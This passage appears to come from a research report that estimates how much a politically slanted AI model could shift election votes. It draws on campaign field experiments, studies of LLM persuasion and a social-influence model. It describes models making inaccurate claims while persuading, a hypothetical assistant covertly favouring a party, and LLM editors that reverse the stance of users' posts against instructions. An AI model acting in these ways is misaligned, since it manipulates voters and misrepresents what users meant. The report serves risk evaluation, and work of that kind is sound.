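Voters who do notice a message have other reasons not to change their minds. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, argue that by the last weeks of a general election, people have already learned from the news whatever they care to remember about the candidates. They also know which party each candidate belongs to, and fewer voters than in the past hold opinions that conflict with their party's. Readers of a leaflet about a candidate's popular tax plan would therefore learn little that could make them switch sides.

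Rival campaigns may also neutralise each other. Each might win votes that the other wins back, or people who hear both sides might be moved by neither. A slanted assistant would be more dangerous in the first case, because it might win votes that no rival wins back. In the second, voters who hear the other side from newspapers or friends would resist the assistant too.

### What 49 field experiments found

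Kalla and Broockman collected 40 field experiments on American campaigns and added nine studies of their own from 2015 and 2016, seven of them randomised. Real campaigns chose the voters and the messages. Kalla and Broockman ran the new studies with Working America, which sends canvassers to people's homes. Voters first completed an online survey with dozens of questions on many subjects, to make them less likely to connect it with the later visit. Canvassers began every visit the same way, then either made the case for a candidate or delivered an unrelated message, depending on random assignment. Both groups later reported whom they supported in follow-up surveys.

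In the earlier studies, contact during the last two months before a general election raised support for a candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from a loss of 0.29 points to a gain of 0.55. When the new studies were included, phone calls and doorstep visits raised support by an average of 0.58 points, with an interval from a loss of 0.50 to a gain of 1.66. Kalla and Broockman conclude that the best estimate of the effect is zero.

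Random assignment also helps to test whether rival campaigns cancel out each other's effects. A rival doesn't know which voters the experiment assigned to be contacted, so it can't try to win back only those voters. If contact won votes that rivals usually won back, the experiments would still show a difference between the two groups. They show almost none, which suggests that most voters are hard to persuade near an election.

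These numbers make it very unlikely that a typical mailing or visit shifts votes by several points just before a general election, but an effect of 0.2 points is well inside both intervals. Among 20 million people, the average of 0.13 points would mean 26,000 votes, with an interval from 58,000 lost to 110,000 gained. In the earlier example, where every margin up to 500,000 votes either way was equally likely, 26,000 switched votes would have a 5% chance of changing the winner. A campaign manager deciding whether to pay canvassers can reasonably treat one voter in 800 as zero, but an evaluator can't, because the evaluator is adding up small effects. The data are also compatible with no effect.

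The average of 0.13 points depends heavily on a single study of political mail, which found an effect of 0.01 points. Judging by the width of the intervals, that study has about 70% of the statistical weight. Only two of the experiments tested online advertisements, and neither could rule out an effect of 3 points in either direction.

Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that most of the experiments measured the effect of one extra contact, and that many effects, each too small to detect, could add up to enough votes to change some elections. They suggest testing this by having a party randomly choose which districts to target with a whole campaign.

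### Effects that fade before polling day

Four of the studies measured whether the effects of early contact lasted, and three of those also tested contact close to the election. The table shows the change in support in percentage points.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured near the election | Contact near the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative elections | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
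| Television, Rick Perry's campaign for governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate election, 2016 | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature, 2015 | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not tested |

Only the immediate effects of early contact are clearly different from zero. The effect of the television advertisements disappeared within a week. The other estimates have margins of error of roughly 3 to 7 points either way, so a small effect could have gone undetected.

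If the voters' assistant persuaded people in June, then, most of the effect might be gone by November. Daily users would keep encountering the slant, but the last column gives little reason to think new messages work near an election.

The sceptics' case is weaker where voters can't rely on party labels. When people voted directly on a policy, campaign contact moved votes by an average of 3.2 points (interval 1.4 to 5.0). In Philadelphia's Democratic mayoral primary, where all the candidates belonged to the same party, Working America's canvassers raised support for their candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. An assistant that favoured one side of a referendum might therefore move more votes than one that favoured a party.

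Even in general elections, campaigns have occasionally found voters they could persuade. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, a group that supported abortion rights surveyed voters and wrote only to those who shared its view. Many of them didn't know that the Republican senator did not consistently support abortion rights. The letters shifted votes by 3.9 points. Kalla and Broockman think such conditions are very rare, partly because most voters don't answer surveys, so campaigns can't tell whom to write to. An assistant may not need a survey, because its users reveal their concerns in the questions they ask, as the renters did.

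### Forty-nine advertisements in one election

A small average could still hide large effects on particular kinds of people. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, looked for such effects during the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks between March and election day, they randomly assigned a new sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans to watch either one or two campaign advertisements or an advertisement for car insurance. Everyone then rated the candidates and said how they planned to vote. They tested 49 advertisements in 59 experiments on 34,000 people.

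On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, a small but statistically significant change. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.7 to 2.1 points. The effect on votes varied between experiments, with an estimated standard deviation of 2 points. With that much variation, a few advertisements could have moved votes by 4 points, but none could have transformed the race. Attacks worked about as well as praise, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly.

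These results count against the idea that large, opposite effects on different groups were cancelling out. They can't exclude strong effects on a few unusual individuals, because the researchers compared only broad groups. They also don't show that advertising is useless, because participants saw only one or two extra advertisements in a campaign that had already broadcast hundreds of thousands. Coppock and colleagues point out that small effects might build up over a campaign and could decide a close election. An extra advertisement worked about as well in the most contested states, where people see far more advertisements, as elsewhere, so there was no sign that viewers had reached a limit.

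Simon and Altay describe two experiments that come closer to testing a whole campaign. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied an eight-month social media campaign that showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each. The effects on turnout were small, but the study was large enough to distinguish them from zero. Allcott and colleagues (2025) removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. This result is harder to interpret, because people stopped seeing both parties' advertisements. If each party's advertisements had been winning votes from the other, removing them all might have changed nothing.

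### What happened in 2024

Simon and Altay apply this research to AI. Before the 2024 elections, prominent commentators predicted that fake videos, targeted advertising and automated misinformation would upend the results. Simon and Altay judge that AI had much less influence than familiar problems such as politicians' willingness to lie.

That is good evidence against the most dramatic predictions, but nobody could have spotted a shift of 0.2 points in the results. A fake video also has to compete for attention with everything else online, whereas an assistant answering a question already has the user's attention.

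Simon and Altay accept that conversations with language models can change opinions, at least when researchers pay people to take part. They doubt that people would engage the same way in ordinary life. They cite a 2024 survey in which 27% of people trusted generative AI for news and information about politics, and only 7% used it for that purpose. However, they expect people to trust models more as AI use grows and accuracy improves, which would weaken their argument.

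Nyhan and colleagues also allow for exceptions. They think AI may affect politics most by making it easier for groups with few resources to monitor people and produce content, and by letting governments that control its development build their preferred narratives into it. The voters' assistant resembles the government case, although a company controls it and the slant may be accidental.

### A message must be received and accepted

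Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) quantify the argument about attention in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They use the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between a voter *receiving* a message and then deciding whether to *accept* it. Most experiments on AI persuasion test only acceptance, because the researchers ensure that every participant receives the message.

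Chen and colleagues tested acceptance in two survey experiments with 10,417 people in total. One concerned whether undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. Its 5,150 participants either discussed the subject with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watched a teacher argue in favor for three minutes, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot raised support for benefits of this kind by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the teacher by 0.35. Five weeks later, a little over half of each effect remained (0.21 and 0.20 points). The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it claimed to be human or said it was an AI.

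The other experiment used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It covered immigration, transgender people's access to public toilets, and the minimum wage, where both the chatbot and the advertisement argued against an increase. The advertisements did slightly better than the chatbot, by 0.06 points on the five-point scale, and were about as good at bringing people over to their side.

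The effects after five weeks look more durable than those of early campaign contact, perhaps because the setting made persuasion easier. Participants gave opinions on policies rather than candidates, in December 2024 and January 2025, after the general election. Kalla and Broockman would expect persuasion to work better under those conditions.

### How Chen and colleagues reached $48

The cost of persuading one person is the cost of reaching someone divided by the chance that the message persuades them. After five weeks, both the teacher's video and the chatbot had raised support for the lower college fees by about 5 percentage points. Chen and colleagues assumed that a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip would have only 1% of that effect, or 0.05 points, because people pay less attention outside an experiment. At election-season prices of $50 per thousand views, one view costs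 5 cents, and the cost per persuaded person is

$0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100.

To find out what it costs to get people talking to a chatbot, the researchers spent $199.74 on advertisements on Facebook's parent company, Meta. These produced 55 conversations at about $3.63 each, and running the model added about 5 cents. This time they assumed that the full 5-point effect would survive, which gives

$3.68 ÷ 0.05 = $74.

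Offering people a dollar to take part reduced the cost to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, reduced it to $48. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the version published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* gives almost the same range, $48 to $75.

The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because Chen and colleagues discounted the video advertisement's effect but not the chatbot's. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the advertisement's effect would remain outside a survey, then used the lowest answer, 1%, rather than the median, 14%. The table shows the results of the same formula under other assumptions.

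| Share of the survey effect that survives | Cost with the advertisement | Cost with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement 1%, chatbot 100% (as in the study) | $100 | $48 to $74 |
| Advertisement 14%, chatbot 100% | $7 | $48 to $74 |
| Both 14% | $7 | $340 to $530 |
| Both 1% | $100 | $4,800 to $7,400 |

Even if the chatbot keeps its full effect, it is cheaper than the advertisement only if the advertisement keeps less than about 2% of its own. Google's figures for this kind of advertisement range from $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, which would reduce the $100 to between $5 and $16. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since the people they recruited through Meta seemed less persuadable or less willing to engage than those on Prolific. They also call the result a cost per vote, although they measured opinions on a policy. Kalla and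 Broockman's evidence suggests that changing someone's choice of candidate would cost much more.

The researchers doubt the threat mainly because this kind of persuasion is hard to scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would change about 5,500 minds. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering a dollar, 73 had a conversation in which they wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would change about 57,000 minds. Even this estimate may be too high, because people tend to respond more readily to a university than to other organisations.

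Campaign chatbots may also put people off. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to judge descriptions of campaign outreach. People found outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom to decide when it aimed to persuade rather than inform. They also judged chatbots more harshly than human campaigners.

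### An assistant people already consult

Many of these obstacles apply to campaigns that have to buy attention. Hendrix (2026) notes in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that millions of people already use chatbots to look up election information. The voters' assistant doesn't have to recruit them, so the only cost left in Chen and colleagues' calculation is the 5 cents for running the model. If each conversation had the full 5-point effect, persuading one person would cost a dollar. The developer would spend the 5 cents on an answer anyway, so slanting it costs nothing extra. Users also don't think of the assistant as a campaign, so they may not feel the distaste that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found.

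Chen, Kalla and Le, three of the researchers behind the cost estimates, have since become more worried. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), they consider newer models substantially more persuasive and a potential threat, partly because people now rely on AI for political information.

Having people's attention doesn't make them accept what they read, however, and many users may never ask about politics. An average shift of 0.2 points across all users would require a larger shift among those who do. If they make up 7% of users, the share in the survey that Simon and Altay cite, support among them would have to rise by 2.9 points. That is well above 1.66 points, the upper end of Kalla and Broockman's interval for personal contact near an election. If a quarter of users asked about politics, a rise of 0.8 points would be enough, and the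 field experiments can't rule that out.

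## Size, duration and reach of AI persuasion

A rise of 0.8 percentage points is less than a tenth of the shift in political opinions that chatbots often produce in experiments. But researchers usually pay people to talk to a model told to persuade them, then measure the shift minutes later. The effect on polling-day votes also depends on how fast the shift fades, how many people ask chatbots about politics, and how the effect of an ordinary answer differs from that of a persuasive conversation.

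### The effect of one conversation

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that argued for one side, and rated it again. They could stop after two exchanges without losing their pay, but conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, final agreement was 9.4 points higher than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

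A point here is a hundredth of the scale, not one person in a hundred. If everyone moved from 60 to 69, the average would rise by 9 points even though nobody changed sides. The results show that conversation changes opinions, but they don't directly measure how many votes would change.

Part of the conversation's persuasive effect came from the back-and-forth. A 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 2.9 points more.

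Larger models tended to be more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Changes developers made after this initial training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This made Llama at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so evaluators can't assume that only the largest models need testing.

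Tailoring the argument to the person helped much less. Giving the model a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some conditions their age, party and other details, added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. The developer who targeted renters would therefore probably have done almost as well with a good general argument. Still, a gain of 0.43 points is large when added up across millions of people.

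The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. It also made some models less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with others. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, nearly seven of them (30%) inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, about one of them (16%) inaccurate, in the average condition.

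The falsehoods don't seem to explain the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested AI persuasion about the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Conversations of three to five rounds changed candidate preferences and voting intentions by substantially more than political advertisements usually do. These changes are harder to dismiss than a shift on an unfamiliar policy, because voters in a national election already know a lot about the candidates.

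Lin and colleagues also found that models supporting right-wing candidates made inaccurate claims more often. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that this happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Voters may therefore get less reliable information from one campaign than from another, even if both use the same model with the same instructions.

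### Newer models against advertisements and experts

In their 2026 comparison of frontier models, Chen and colleagues counted how many people supported a policy, so their results are easier to convert into votes. In their first experiment, chatbots arguing that undocumented immigrants should qualify for lower college fees raised support by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. Chatbots raised opposition to a minimum wage increase by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. The second comparison is less reliable because a technical fault left the video blank and the researchers had to adapt a figure from an earlier study.

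In the second experiment, newer models argued against whatever view the participant already held. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest persuasive effect, at 18.7 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 at 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 at 14.7, and xAI's Grok 4 at 11.8.

Telling models to rely on facts gave no overall advantage this time. It helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. An evaluator who tested GPT-5 only with this instruction, which had worked best on older models, would have measured about half of its potential persuasive effect.

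*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compares AI with human persuaders including world debating champions, who chose the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinions on a 0 to 100 scale, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
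|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | About 9.7 |
| AI without these limits | About 13 |

The last two rows suggest why the AI won. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 under human limits. Its advantage came mostly from volume, and depends on people being willing to read that much. An assistant that mentions a party in passing, in a short answer to a practical question, loses most of this advantage.

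Participants were also poor at noticing when a persuader made things up. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that it had lied or invented something. User complaints would therefore be a poor way for a developer to find out whether its assistant misleads users.

### Where opinions and actions diverge

An election depends on what people do, and *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a conversation with an AI model can change what they do. The study asked people in the UK to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty, by entering a name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with a model that argued for the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment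 and 19.7 in another.

Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the effect on people's opinions was almost uncorrelated with the effect on whether they signed a petition (correlation 0.05). In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for increasing support for a petition, but the worst for getting people to sign it. Giving facts still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points when the model could choose freely among all the strategies.

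The two effects also occurred mostly in different people. Opinions shifted mainly among those who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did. Campaigns call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilisation. The voters' assistant could therefore help a party by getting more of its supporters to vote, without changing anyone's mind, and a test that measures only opinions would not detect this. Each extra supporter who votes adds one vote to the margin, while each person who switches sides adds two, so 80,000 extra supporters would have the same effect as 40,000 people switching.

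*AI out-persuades expert humans* found a similar effect on donations. Participants who talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by less than 7 pence.

These actions are easy. Signing takes a minute, and the bonus was money participants had only just received. Voting for a different party can mean going against family, friends and years of habit, so a 20-point effect on petitions doesn't imply a nearly as large effect on votes.

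### Who moves and who doesn't

All these figures are averages over people who reacted very differently. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average condition moved participants by 9.4 points overall, but those who had initially disagreed by 15.2. The most persuasive combination moved them by 15.9 and 26.1 points, respectively. Part of the difference arises because someone who starts at 90 on a 100-point scale can move up by only 10 points.

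In the contest with human experts, 48% of participants who opposed the AI's position before the conversation supported it afterwards. For the groups of human persuaders, the share was between 24% and 34%. The average of 13 points doesn't show how many opponents crossed the midpoint from opposition to support.

These differences seem to be more about how far people move than about which arguments move them. If different people needed very different arguments, personalisation should have helped more than it did. In an election, people's starting point on the scale also matters. A shift of 10 points among people at 45 could change many votes, while the same shift among people at 10 might change none.

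### How quickly the effect fades

Four experiments went back to participants weeks or months after a conversation with an AI persuader.

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | More than a month | About a third |
| The earlier experiment on college fees | Five weeks | About 58% |
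| *AI out-persuades expert humans* | 5 to 10 months | About 14% |

The last row comes from 2,782 people who rated their opinions again in September 2026. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining effect is hard to explain as politeness toward the researchers, because people still showed it months later.

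The effect on donations, by contrast, was no longer detectable about four and a half months later. When the same people then received another £1, those who had talked with the AI did not give a detectably larger share of it than the control group. But the charity kept the original donations. Persuasion doesn't have to last to affect what people do straight away, such as how they fill in a postal ballot while consulting an assistant.

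The figures also suggest that fading slows down. If about 39% of an effect survived each month, less than 1% would be left after five months, not 14%. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different issues and models. But it matters for an assistant that people use all year. Suppose it moves its users by 0.2 points every month, and each shift drops to 39% after one month and then stays at 14%. After a year the total is

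0.2 + 0.078 + (10 × 0.028) ≈ 0.56 points.

If each shift instead kept shrinking to 39% of its size every month, the total would never exceed 0.33 points.

### Whether repeated messages add up

That calculation assumes the twelfth month's answers work as well as the first month's. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) tried to test this kind of assumption with partisan news in *Dynamic Persuasion*. In their first experiment, Americans read an article from Fox News against legalising marijuana, an article from the more liberal channel MSNBC in favour of it, or an article about grocery shopping. A week later they read another article, and a week after that they answered questions again.

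The Fox article made opinions more conservative, and the effect was still there two weeks later. The MSNBC article had no clear effect at any point. In two later experiments on large technology companies, participants chose which of nine companies the government should break up. An MSNBC video raised the number they chose by 0.49 at first and by 0.23 a week later. Fox articles lowered it by 0.21 at first, but their effect was close to zero a week later. The effects of some brief messages can thus last at least a week, though nobody could have predicted from the first day's results which effects would last.

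The test of repetition was inconclusive because it had too few participants. With three kinds of article in each of two weeks, there were nine possible sequences, and no more than 148 people followed any one of them. The estimated effect of two Fox articles was anywhere from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one. Baum and colleagues calculated how many participants a better experiment would need and concluded that the number was unrealistic. It would need so many because it would have to detect the difference between two small effects.

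Other evidence is mixed. Baum and colleagues describe an experiment by Matthew Levendusky in which a second exposure to partisan news had a further effect, but a smaller one than the first. Another study found that repetition had no further effect. Among real audiences, opinions and votes have shifted over the years where people watch partisan channels, but those viewers chose what to watch, so the channels may not be the cause.

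An assistant isn't quite like a repeated article, because each question gives it a new subject and new facts. If people are persuaded by the volume of information, this variety might help effects build up. But a user who hears a party praised in twenty different answers may also begin to notice the pattern. None of these experiments measured the effects of daily use over months.

### How ordinary users differ from paid participants

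People in these experiments were paid and had agreed to talk about politics. In the first experiment of the 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues, a typical participant typed 68 words and received 614 from the chatbot. Conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans* lasted a median of 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would keep up such demanding discussions voluntarily, and think this is perhaps the most important limit on their findings. Participants also heard only one side during the conversation, while a voter may see a rival's advertisement an hour later.

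The model's task was different too. Researchers told it to change the participant's mind, often about a policy on which people had weak opinions. The voters' assistant answers questions its users choose, and its slant may amount to one favourable adjective. *AI out-persuades expert humans* cites research in which ordinary exchanges with chatbots also shifted political views, so a model doesn't need a persuasive goal to have some effect. But we can't infer the size of that effect from the effects of open persuasion.

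In some ways, ordinary users are easier to influence than study participants. Participants in Lin and colleagues' election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia notes. Someone who asks an assistant when the polls close has no reason to be on guard. Users can also return hundreds of times, while most participants had one conversation or a few.

The assistant may also replace a newspaper that is more slanted in the same direction, in which case the reader's vote could move away from the assistant's lean. Experiments that compare a persuasive chat with an unrelated one can't detect this effect.

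### How many people it reaches

Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that researchers have concentrated on how persuasive messages are, when the number of people who see them matters more. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while a very persuasive message is rarely even tens of times as persuasive as an average one. An average message that reaches a very large audience will therefore usually change more minds than a very persuasive one that doesn't.

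The experiments on chatbots fit this argument. Of the four newest models that Chen and colleagues tested, the most persuasive had about 1.6 times the effect of the least persuasive, while a popular assistant can easily have a hundred times as many users as a minor one.

To win over 40,000 people with a chatbot as effective as those in the experiment on college fees (20.3 points per conversation), a campaign would have to talk with about 197,000 people. If fewer than 1% of those who saw an invitation started a conversation, as in the trial on Meta described earlier, the campaign would have to advertise to about 22 million people. The voters' assistant already has 20 million users, so it could win over the same number with an effect one hundredth as large.

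Campaigns can also reach voters by text message, without waiting for them to visit a website. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans*, political campaigns send billions of texts in each election cycle, and some now reportedly use AI to hold two-way conversations with voters. The paper cites a July 2026 report by the American broadcaster NPR and a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. A text that nobody answers is more like a leaflet than a conversation, so the number of replies would be a better measure of the reach of AI persuasion than the number of texts.

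Hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose assistants each week, so the assistants don't need to send messages to reach them. Some of those conversations are about politics, but how many is uncertain. The survey that Simon and Altay cite found that 7% of people used generative AI for political news in 2024, but AI use has grown quickly since. A question about rent or hospital waiting times can also lead to a political answer without the user thinking of it as political news.

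### Three estimates for the voters' assistant

The estimates below multiply the number of users by five factors, rather than applying the experiment on college fees directly to all 20 million users. The direct calculation would give about 4 million switched votes, but it wrongly assumes that everyone has a long political conversation on polling day and votes for a candidate as readily as they agree with a policy.

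| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users who ask about politics | 7% | 25% | 50% |
| Rise in support after one persuasive conversation, in percentage points | 13.6 | 17 | 20.3 |
| Share of this that survives outside a paid survey, for votes on candidates | 1% | 8% | 14% |
| Strength of a whole campaign's slanted answers, compared with that conversation | 10% | 50% | 100% |
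| Share of the effect left on polling day | 14% | 33% | 58% |
| **Votes switched** | **About 27** | **About 11,000** | **About 165,000** |

The lowest value for the share of users who ask about politics comes from the 2024 survey, and the two higher values are assumptions. For the rise in support, the low and high values are the minimum wage and college fees results from the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, and the middle value is the midpoint between them. The shares of that rise left on polling day come from the follow-ups after 5 to 10 months, more than a month, and five weeks.

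The share of the effect that remains outside a survey is much harder to justify. The 1% and 14% are the lowest and median expert guesses about video advertisements from the earlier cost estimates, and applying them to chatbots and votes is an assumption. The 8% comes from dividing one measured effect of human persuaders by another. Phone calls and doorstep visits near general elections moved votes by 0.58 points in Kalla and Broockman's field experiments, while professional canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points in *AI out-persuades expert humans*. But the 6.9 points are on a scale of agreement with British policies, while the 0.58 points are American votes, with a margin of error that includes zero. At the top of that margin, the share would be 24%.

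No experiment supports the figures for the strength of a campaign's slanted answers. They are based on a guess that months of slight bias might have anywhere from a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation to the same effect.

The high estimate is about 6,000 times the low one. If the margins are equally likely, as assumed earlier, the assistant would have a 0.005% chance of changing the winner on the low estimate, 2% on the middle one and 33% on the high one. These figures leave out any influence users pass on to other people.

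Most of the uncertainty comes from the 8% and the strength of the slanted answers. If the other factors keep their middle values, replacing the 8% with 1% reduces the total to about 1,400 votes, and replacing it with 14% raises it to about 20,000. Varying the strength of the slanted answers in the same way gives a range of 2,200 to 22,000. Varying the effect of a persuasive conversation, which researchers have measured with tens of thousands of participants, only moves the total between 9,000 and 13,000. A good study of ordinary use could therefore narrow the estimate far more than another experiment of that kind.

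The 40,000 votes in the original example are between the middle and high estimates. The middle estimate would rise to about 45,000 votes if half of the users asked about politics and a campaign's worth of slanted answers had the same effect as one full persuasive conversation.

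## Spread through social networks

The middle estimate of 11,000 switched votes counts only people who use the assistant. Users who switch may also persuade their friends, or their friends may talk them out of switching. In the Facebook turnout experiment, about 280,000 of the 340,000 extra votes came from close friends of people shown a message encouraging them to vote. If support for a party spread in the same proportion, 11,000 votes would become about 62,000. But party support may spread less, because people are more likely to argue with a friend who has switched parties than with one who encourages them to vote.

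An AI system can also influence people who never use it. If it edits their friends' posts, they read opinions that their friends don't quite hold. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, by Tsirtsis and colleagues, measures how AI editing changes the opinions in posts, then models what happens as people react to one another's edited posts.

### Edits that change a post's opinion

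Tsirtsis and colleagues had nine language models improve posts that people had written on Twitter and turn one-sentence arguments into posts. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a tool for improving posts, which it withdrew in 2026. The texts in the study covered 13 contested topics, and the researchers instructed the models to keep the user's voice and meaning. They then used automatic classifiers to score the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

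The models shifted the opinions anyway. On average, Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, moved posts about feminism, abortion, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump toward support, and posts about atheism toward opposition. These averages exclude posts whose stance the model reversed, since users would be unlikely to publish them. The table shows how often models from three companies reversed a post's stance.

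| Topic and direction of reversal | Gemma 3 12B (Google) | Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism, against to for | 60.8% | 35.7% | 18.8% |
| Feminism, for to against | 0.4% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Gun control, against to for | 31.6% | 14.7% | 20.8% |
| Gun control, for to against | 0.2% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty, for to against | 21.8% | 15.4% | 11.2% |
| Death penalty, against to for | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
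| Atheism, for to against | 19.3% | 7.8% | 1.5% |
| Atheism, against to for | 1.3% | 2.4% | 3.6% |

In one case, a Twitter user asked whether the country was so desperate that it would consider a woman over 60 for president. Qwen3 32B's "improved" version of the post praised the resilience and wisdom of such a leader.

The exact rates are uncertain because the classifiers matched human labels on only 87% of the original posts and 90% of the arguments, and no human readers scored the edited versions. The classifiers may also wrongly label a cheerful tone as support. That error can't explain all of the measured shifts, though, since the edits moved texts about the death penalty toward opposition.

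Models from different families mostly leaned the same way, perhaps because their developers trained them on much of the same internet text. GPT-5.6 Luna reversed fewer posts than Gemma, but its reversals on feminism, gun control and the death penalty ran in the same direction. Shared leans don't cancel out, so competition between developers offers less protection than one might hope.

A developer can't reliably find this kind of lean by asking a model for its opinion. Across models and topics, the correlation between the opinion a model expressed and the direction of its edits was only 0.41. The models expressed positive views of atheism when asked directly, but their edits tended to shift posts against it.

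### When a small bias grows

Tsirtsis and colleagues adapt a standard model of social influence by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen. Everyone starts with an opinion between 0 and 1. In each round, people form a new opinion by taking a weighted average of their starting opinion and the opinions their contacts seem to hold. The weight they give to their starting opinion is their *stubbornness*, λ. Someone with λ = 0.2 gives 20% of the weight to their starting opinion and 80% to their contacts' apparent opinions.

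The AI system changes what the contacts seem to think. In the simplest version of the model, it pulls every opinion part of the way toward one fixed point, and *m* is the share of the original opinion that it preserves. Suppose *m* is 0.9, the average opinion is 0.4, and the fixed point is 0.6. Editing then moves the average post a tenth of the way from 0.4 to 0.6, which is a shift of 0.02. To find the long-run change in people's average opinion, we multiply this one-time shift by

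(1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)].

With *m* at 0.9 and λ at 0.2, the multiplier is 0.8 ÷ 0.28, or about 2.9, and the shift grows from 0.02 to about 0.057. If λ is 0.6, the multiplier is 0.4 ÷ 0.64, or 0.625, and the shift shrinks from 0.02 to 0.0125. With *m* still at 0.9, the shift grows only if λ, the weight people give their starting opinion, is below about 0.47.

When λ = 0.2, people absorb 80% of the 0.02 bias in the first round, so the average opinion moves by 0.016. The shift then grows because their next posts start from this new average. The AI system preserves 90% of the change and adds the same bias again, and readers absorb 80% of the result. Each round therefore adds 72% as much as the round before (0.8 × 0.9), and the total levels off at 0.016 ÷ 0.28, or about 0.057.

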